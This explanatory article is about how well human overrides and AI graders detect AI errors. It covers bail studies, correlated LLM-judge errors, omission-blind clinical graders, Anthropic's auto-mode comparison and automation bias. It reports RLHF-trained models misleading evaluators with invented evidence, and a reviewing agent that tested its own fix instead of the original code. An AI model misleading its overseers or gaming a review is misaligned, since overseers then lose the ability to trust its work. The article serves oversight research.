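*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses differences in leniency between judges to compare their decisions with an algorithm's. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. A researcher removes from the lenient judge's 90 the ten whom the algorithm scores as riskiest, leaving 80 people whose outcomes are all known. If 8 of them commit misconduct, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to detain.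 *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) also compares judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, and finds that the algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) extended the approach to judges who see an algorithm's advice and can override it. The study covered 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm was a points system based mostly on criminal history, current charges and age. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

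The researchers estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone by comparing judges who had released different shares of the defendants at or below a given risk score. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, the estimated misconduct rate if the court released everyone up to that score. Repeating this for many scores allowed the researchers to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge would look more skilled than a lenient one merely for releasing fewer people.

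The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. Good and bad judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have identified the good judges from their override rates. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider.

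This result depends heavily on random assignment. When Angelova and colleagues ignored it and assumed the best or worst about everyone in detention, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have been worse than the algorithm. Their narrower answer also assumes that the extended line is accurate and that judges should consider only misconduct, an assumption local law supports. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. A company using the method would need to assign cases by rotation rather than by difficulty, and would probably be unable to rank its reviewers with it.

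Override rates can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) also report, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. A court that tracked only its override rate would have seen a dip that neither a better algorithm nor tired judges would explain. Judges may have followed the advice because doing so protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that recommendations change how much a judge stands to lose from a decision.

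### Hiding the advice at random

An organization can also randomize whether the reviewer sees the AI's advice. Reviewers still make every decision, so nobody is released or refused at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first-arrest cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received a risk score and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without it.

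Nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have offended without it. Randomization gets around this because that unknown quantity is about the same in both groups. Let p be the share of people who would offend if released without bail, B the share who must post bail, and R the share released without bail who then offend. The judge makes two kinds of mistake. One is releasing people who offend, which is R. The other is requiring bail from people who would not have offended. Since p − R of those who had to post bail would have offended, the rest, B − (p − R), are mistakes. Adding the two gives

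Error rate = 2R + B − p

The researchers cannot calculate this for either group, because p is unknown. But p cancels when they subtract one group's figure from the other's. Suppose that with 1,000 cases in each group, showing the advice raises the number of people who must post bail from 250 to 260 and lowers the number who offend after release from 150 to 145. The change in errors is 2 × (−5) + 10, or zero, because the judge has stopped five more offenders but also required bail from five more people who did not need it.

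The method requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score, and that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's other decisions. It shows whether the advice improves decisions, but does not measure the AI's own error rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 24.5% when it was shown. Only the second figure is an override rate. The first is a baseline that shows how often the two disagree when the judge hasn't seen the recommendation. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often but did not significantly change the accuracy of the decisions, and the researchers found no sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

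The researchers also estimated that following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. The Wisconsin score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, so much of the score's extra harshness may come from where its designers set the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, avoided such a difference by comparing the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. Both results can be true, because an algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if its cutoff is too strict. The studies also covered different courts and different scores.

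Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Man and machine* and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026), on a newer randomized trial in Utah, may allow firmer comparisons because it also uses all the information the judges had, including written affidavits.

A company whose staff approve AI recommendations could run a small version of the Wisconsin trial by hiding the recommendation in a random 5% of cases. Reviewers would have to decide those cases on their own, which takes longer, but the company would learn how often they disagree with the AI when they have not seen its answer. If that rate stays at 10% for a year while the override rate falls from 8% to 3%, the AI's recommendations have not moved closer to what reviewers would decide alone. The more likely explanation for the fall is that reviewers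 have become more willing to go along with the AI.

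## Using AI graders, and cases people cannot judge

Blind re-review takes hours of skilled work, and outcomes may take years to appear, so many organizations have a second AI model grade the first one's decisions. This *AI grader*, which researchers usually call an LLM (large language model) judge, reads a decision with the evidence for it and marks it right or wrong. It can grade every decision a company makes, at a small cost per case. Some organizations also hope it can assess work their own reviewers can't, such as a long change to unfamiliar code.

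A grader can stand in for ground truth only if its mistakes are largely unrelated to those of the AI and the reviewers. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and reviewers catch the 60 most obvious ones. A grader that also detects obvious errors more easily might find 55 of those 60, but only 15 of the 40 that reviewers missed. Even if it never marks a correct decision as wrong, the measured error count will be 70 instead of 100, and the reviewers' measured catch rate will be 79% (55 of 70) instead of 60%.

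### Different models, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors than weaker ones, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a grader accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. If a company upgrades its AI and its grader together, the measured error rate may fall partly because the two now share more mistakes.

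Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models can be expected to share some errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, adjusted for this and for the difficulty of each question, and still found significant overlap in errors among 18 models. Graders that shared more errors with a model tended to accept more of its wrong answers (a correlation of about 0.5).

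A common precaution is to let several graders vote. How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between their errors. A panel of n graders carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Ten graders built from smaller models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders, but they were much less accurate. Adding small models to a panel of large ones brought in more independent information, but the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate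 than the three large models' vote (91.5% against 93.3%).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine mostly older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

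Some errors that AI graders share may be errors in the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 mistakes that one grading model had made with high confidence. Other AI judges repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats would have been expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the written criterion pointed clearly to one answer and the human label departed from it. When every grader disagrees with the human label, someone should recheck the case before counting it against the graders.

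Models can also favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answers more favorably than other judges ranked them. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, that marked their own work down.

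### Graders that check too little or reject too much

Telling an AI grader how reliable another AI is can change how thoroughly it checks that AI's work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The grader passed no wrong figures when it was given the drafting model's true error rate. When Lijo gave it a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used a single model, but the result resembles automation bias in people and is a good reason to leave claims about the AI's reliability out of the grader's instructions.

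The AI's explanation can mislead a grader too. In a task from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every model endorsed a bug because the comments and the description of the change both described what the code was supposed to do, not what it did. The reviewing agents rarely ran the code they were judging.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report the most discouraging figures. They had ten coding agents each review 2,180 programs, half of which failed hidden tests. The agents were right 53% of the time overall. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a grader that rejects 41% of correct work will wrongly reject about 390 of the 950 correct ones. The wrong programs were ones an agent had already submitted as finished, so they probably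 contained few obvious mistakes, but an organization most needs help finding the less obvious ones.

Letting the grader run code does not guarantee a better result. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run programs accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18.2%). It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix, so it never tested the original.

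### Missing information in clinical notes

A grader's accuracy can also depend on the type of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested graders on notes that AI tools write from recordings of medical consultations. Earlier audits by people had found that 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes were omissions, such as leaving out an allergy the patient mentioned.

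The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a version containing one known error. They measured how often a grader scored the flawed version below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight grader setups, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When graders saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of the setups reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than clean notes. New wording, voting and automated tuning of the instructions made graders stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at telling flawed notes from clean ones.

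Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to examine. In a separate study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to models. If a hospital relied on such a grader, its measured error rate could fall when its note-writing tool began to omit more and invent less.

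### Correcting AI grades with a human sample

An organization can still use a flawed grader if it measures how far the grader's results differ from people's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an error rate, the formula is

Corrected E = grader's rate on all decisions − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

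Suppose an AI grader marks 4% of 50,000 decisions as wrong. People also grade a random sample of 1,000, of which the grader marks 4.5% as wrong and people mark 3%. Subtracting that 1.5-point difference from the grader's overall 4% gives a corrected estimate of 2.5%. This is lower than the people's 3% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of decisions that the grader marks as wrong than the full set does.

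The margin of error depends on how often people and the grader fault the same cases. With 95% confidence it is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the grader's marks ÷ N)

Here n is the 1,000 decisions graded both ways and N is the 50,000 graded by the model. The difference for a decision is 1 if only the grader faults it, −1 if only people do, and 0 if they agree. People faulted 30 decisions in the sample and the grader faulted 45. The margin is about 0.8 points if the grader's 45 include all 30 that people faulted, 1.0 if they include only 25, and 1.2 if they include only 20. The human sample alone would give a margin of 1.1 points, so adding a poor grader makes the estimate less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes refinements that prevent this.

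Even in the best of these cases, 50,000 machine grades add less precision than 1,000 more human grades would. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that partly explains this. As Kohli summarizes it, if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The method requires little of the AI grader, but people must grade a random sample of the same decisions. If they skip cases they find too hard, the correction will not apply to those cases, and Song and colleagues show that this can bias the estimate. The AI grader's version and instructions must also stay the same for every decision.

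A company should not tune the grader on the 1,000 decisions it uses to correct the grader's results. If it rewrites the instructions until the grader agrees with people on those decisions, the grader will look more accurate there than it is on the other 50,000. The company should use one set of human grades to improve the grader and a fresh set to correct its results. It also needs new human grades each time the AI or the grader changes, since a grader may share more errors with the new model than with the old one. To find C and M, it should make the correction separately for approved and overridden decisions.

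The corrected figure estimates what people would have found if they had graded everything, so it includes the effect of their mistakes and still needs the correction for imperfect re-reviewers. For example, if people miss 40% of the errors and never mark a correct decision as wrong, a corrected estimate of 2.5% means a true rate of about 4.2%. Expert labels can be less accurate than they appear. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians, every note differed from the transcript of its consultation in at least one material way.

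### Anthropic's re-graded sessions

Anthropic used an AI grader to compare manual approval in Claude Code with auto mode, in which a second model checks each action. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and separately from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

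Anthropic reported that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level the company tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode. The flagged sessions would then include 63 serious cases under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode loses its advantage once its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if longer sessions give the safety systems more chances to flag something minor, but Anthropic's post does not give the flagging rates.

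Both figures exclude harm that the safety systems missed. If the model that checks actions in auto mode tends to miss the same harms as those systems and the grader, auto mode will look safer than it is, because the harmful actions it lets through are likely to go uncounted. Users also chose their own mode during those months, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run under a user's standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

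The result agrees with Anthropic's test on 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. That test didn't select sessions by flagging, although it used a planted command in an artificial project. The company could make the comparison of real sessions convincing by publishing the flagging rates, grading a random sample of unflagged sessions in each mode, and having people grade some sessions from both modes without knowing which mode was used.

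### When approval rises and correctness does not

Human grades become unreliable when the graders cannot tell good work from bad. Developers often train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to rate highly. If people sometimes rate convincing mistakes highly, the training may lead the model to make more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained the first with a reward that imitated human ratings, either of answers in general or of arguments about such passages. They rewarded the second for passing two simple tests, similar to tests that people had written in a pilot. They then gave 35 people three minutes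 to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. The last two columns of the table give the catch rate on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
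| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). On the questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. An organization in this position would see overrides fall while the error rate stayed the same, and might blame its reviewers for inattention even though the errors had become harder to spot. A second group of reviewers with the same skills and time limits would miss many of the same errors.

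The cause of this result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check whether they were. In their own run of the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

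Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the three settings, the questions with general ratings, using full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so the original result did not reappear. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but probably not the whole original result. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since people checking an AI's work often lack time to read everything. The original paper does not mention this choice.

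The critics did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or re-run the other two settings. In the programming setting, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

The criticism does not overturn the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these trained models, even though they checked no less carefully. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary, well-built RLHF produces this effect, or show how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. A company whose AI learns from its reviewers' approvals should therefore not use those approvals as evidence that the AI has improved.

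### What can stand in for human judgment

Some work can be checked without relying on how convincing it looks. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, software can verify every step, so nobody has to follow the argument. Programmers can use the same approach to prove that a program meets a written specification. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself.

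Tests that run a program are easier to write than proofs, but they cover only the situations someone thought of, and it matters who writes them. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last, and graded every step with hidden tests taken from the projects' original developers. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance that they would submit faulty work as finished. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, or 59% if they were told once that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it. An organization that measures errors this way should keep its tests hidden from the AI and use many more than the two simple tests used to reward the programming model in Wen's study.

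Delayed outcomes are also hard to influence with a good argument. A forecast of next month's demand will prove right or wrong however well the AI explains it. Evidence from outcomes has the gaps described in the previous section, but it may be the only evidence available when no reviewer can follow the AI's reasoning.

When none of these checks can cover a whole decision, people or graders may be able to check it in parts. Fox and colleagues recovered some of the missed omissions by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which did the whole procedure in a single step, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The first version and the best ordinary grader disagreed on ten notes, and a physician who co-wrote the study, judging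 blind, sided with the first version every time.

Both versions still missed most omissions, and their totals can mislead. If one note in ten had an omission, the second version would flag about 9.3% of all notes, close to the true rate, but roughly 60% of the flagged notes would have no omission. Checking in parts also can't show whether correct parts lead to a correct decision. A loan recommendation may list every debt accurately and still be wrong about whether the applicant can afford to repay.

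## What studies show about whether overrides follow errors

The link between overrides and errors depends on whether reviewers' catch rate (C) and mistaken-override rate (M) stay the same when the AI's error rate (E) changes. Experimenters can test this by controlling how often the AI is wrong. In several studies, people caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rarer. In one, they caught fewer as a session went on, even though the AI had not changed.

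### Why a better AI might get less checking

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who decides whether to interview a candidate. An AI gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1. The recruiter can act on the score alone, or study the application and learn for certain whether the candidate is good. The payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the effort of studying the application subtracts k.

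The recruiter first works out how likely the candidate is to be good:

Probability = s^(a−1) × p ÷ [s^(a−1) × p + (1 − s)^(a−1) × (1 − p)]

Here s is the AI's score, p is the share of candidates who are good, and a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, the score carries no information, and as a rises, the scores of good and bad candidates separate. If the probability that a candidate is good, given the score, is below k or above 1 − k, acting on the score will be wrong less than k of the time, so studying the application isn't worth the effort. More candidates fall in those two ranges when the AI is more precise.

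Suppose half the candidates are good and k is 0.1. The model then gives these figures:

| AI error rate | Applications studied | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 41% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 6.25% | 20% | 82% | 1.1% |
| 3.1% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% |

When the AI's error rate first halves, missed errors rise by more than half, then fall as the AI improves further. The recruiter in the second row is not careless by the model's standard, because they study 39 fewer applications in every 100 and let through less than one extra wrong decision. An employer who cares about wrong decisions but not the recruiter's effort would still be worse off.

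In the model, effort always produces the right answer, so M is zero. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension to remain if effort only makes the right answer more likely.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the recruiters' judgments could be checked against independent test results. Some recruiters, chosen at random, had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover the last 32 applications, since the first 12 were for practice, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

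The last two rows of the table come from combining the study's averages with the formula for decisions that have two possible answers.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions that were right | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Implied catch rate | – | 95% | 52% | – |
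| Implied mistaken-override rate | – | 31% | 22% | 15% |

Recruiters overrode the better AI much less often (26% compared with 47%), and their implied catch rate was lower too. The 95% catch rate is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI got 28% of all applications wrong, so these estimates are rough. The two AIs also made different mistakes. If the better AI's remaining errors were harder to spot, the catch rate would have been lower even if recruiters put in the same effort.

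The evidence is weak for the paper's best-known claim, that recruiters with the better (85%) AI made worse decisions. The difference in the share of right decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were. The difference in time is much clearer, with recruiters who had the weaker AI spending about 11 seconds longer on each application. But those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, and all groups opened about the same number of sections of each application. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters more careful, rather than the better one making them less careful.

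Despite this extra care, the weaker AI's users did not do noticeably better than the AI alone. Users of the 85% AI did about 11 points worse than if they had accepted all its recommendations, because they overrode so many correct ones.

Other research suggests that people can check too little and override too much at the same time. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Reduced effort lowers C and underweighting the AI raises M, so an override rate that combines the two might barely change.

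### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005 and 2007 on visual search, the kind of task that radiologists and airport baggage screeners do. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

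Epping and colleagues first reanalyzed laboratory experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, knowing what proportion of each to expect. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms, so at least part of the change in miss rate came from how readily they called a cell cancerous.

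At 10%, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did, because when each voter is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority is even more likely to miss it. The same problem would arise if a company required two of three reviewers to object before it overrode an AI. Letting any one reviewer reject a decision would raise C, but every reviewer's mistaken overrides would also take effect.

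The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users label medical images in contests for prize money. A third of the images were test cases on which people learned the right answer, and the researchers varied the share of these that were cancerous. Among the unlabeled images, 20% of the cells were cancerous in every group. When the test cases matched that 20%, individuals missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half the test cases were cancerous, individuals missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, although the unlabeled images were the same.

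Accuracy also depended on how people gave their answers. When 20% of test cases were cancerous, pooling nine yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities instead, and the researchers corrected for their tendency to guess too low, the pooled answers missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3%.

These people were labeling cells, not reviewing an AI's decisions, and even the rarest targets were more common than many AI systems' errors. Still, the field experiment suggests a remedy that organizations can use, which is to plant known errors among real cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This should raise C, but probably M as well, so the organization needs to measure both.

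The prevalence effect can also distort blind re-review, because re-reviewers who read a random sample of a good AI's work see few errors too. Suppose the true error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the share of errors that re-reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%. If they never mark correct work as wrong, the measured error rate falls from 4.5% to 1.75%, which exaggerates the improvement. An organization should therefore re-estimate its re-reviewers' accuracy whenever the AI's error rate changes much.

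### When the AI gets worse

An AI can also fail after a long period of working well, for example because of a software fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

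The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, every correct answer there was an override, so the override rate and the catch rate (C) were both 58%. The first block had too few errors to give a useful catch rate, but with an AI error rate of 10% and a final accuracy of 81%, physicians must have overridden between 9% and 29% of the AI's answers. Overrides therefore followed errors only loosely, rising by 29 to 49 percentage points while the error rate rose by 90.

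The fall in accuracy does not prove that the physicians became less vigilant. If they had caught 58% of errors and overridden 16% of correct answers throughout, their accuracy would still have fallen from 81% to 58%. However, their vigilance did not rise enough to make up for the AI's failure. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

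Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which is often suggested as a way to keep people engaged. In the last block they caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had not become less accurate, so some of them must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their own answers also began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

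The AI got worse faster than most real systems would, always in the same order, and the physicians had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture as an extra clue that something was wrong, so nobody can tell how much of the 58% was due to that clue. Physicians at work would have more information about the patient but less time.

### When the AI stays the same

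Anthropic's test of permission prompts comes closest to isolating a change in the reviewer. Testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked about the same share regardless of session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the test measured, and none of their own work was at risk. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. But the fall is hard to defend as sensible learning that the system was safe, because 50 harmless commands in a row are still consistent with a danger rate of up to about 6%.

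### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

People sometimes catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

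The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mark. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases it marked, but only 57% of those it marked because of the fault. If the faulty marks count as errors, C was 43%. Workers overrode 34% of all marks, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones.

Workers did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. These outcomes exist only for cases that workers investigated, so they can't show how many at-risk children workers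 missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the records that the model had misread. They had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret those records. The tool also showed them only a score, without a list of its inputs, which might have discouraged them from checking the original records. The study used past records and could not test these explanations separately. A worker who relied mainly on the call would also have disagreed with the faulty scores more often, even without noticing a fault.

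Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries. The researchers think military education contributed, but the experiment could not separate its effect from those of other differences between cadets and the public.

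The paper also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A worker hired when a reliable AI is already in use might therefore lack both the call workers' earlier training and any experience of the AI failing.

### When people cannot tell

A low catch rate can also mean the task is too hard for the reviewers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, chose questions on which an AI model's confidence was low, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. They showed 46 people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People adopted a suggestion in 77% of cases where the model was right and 61% of cases where it was wrong.

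If rejecting both suggestions counts as an override, M is 23% and C is 39%. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions (62%), so the override rate was about 33%. The signal detection measure d′ is only about 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the starting reviewers in the earlier table, so these people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

These figures depend on what counts as an override. When the model was wrong, 22% of the people who adopted one of its suggestions still answered correctly, presumably because they had picked its second choice. If choosing anything other than the model's main answer counts as an override, C rises to at least 52% and M to about 39%.

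Only 29% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly, so by the first definition people rejected 39% of the model's errors but corrected only about 11%. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. But on the questions the model got wrong, a separate group who worked without help answered only 19% correctly, compared with 25% for those who saw its suggestions. Many people who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have given another wrong answer without it. The participants were all lay people recruited online. Asking reviewers like these to pay more attention would achieve little, though specialists might do much better.

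### When less checking is sensible

A team that catches fewer errors than before may be right to check less. Suppose checking a decision costs $10 of a reviewer's time and finds 60% of errors, and each missed error costs the company $1,000. At a 5% error rate, each check saves an average of $30. At 1%, it saves $6, which is less than the check costs. If reviewers can't tell in advance which decisions are more likely to be wrong, the company should stop checking once the error rate falls below about 1.7%, and C would drop from 60% to zero.

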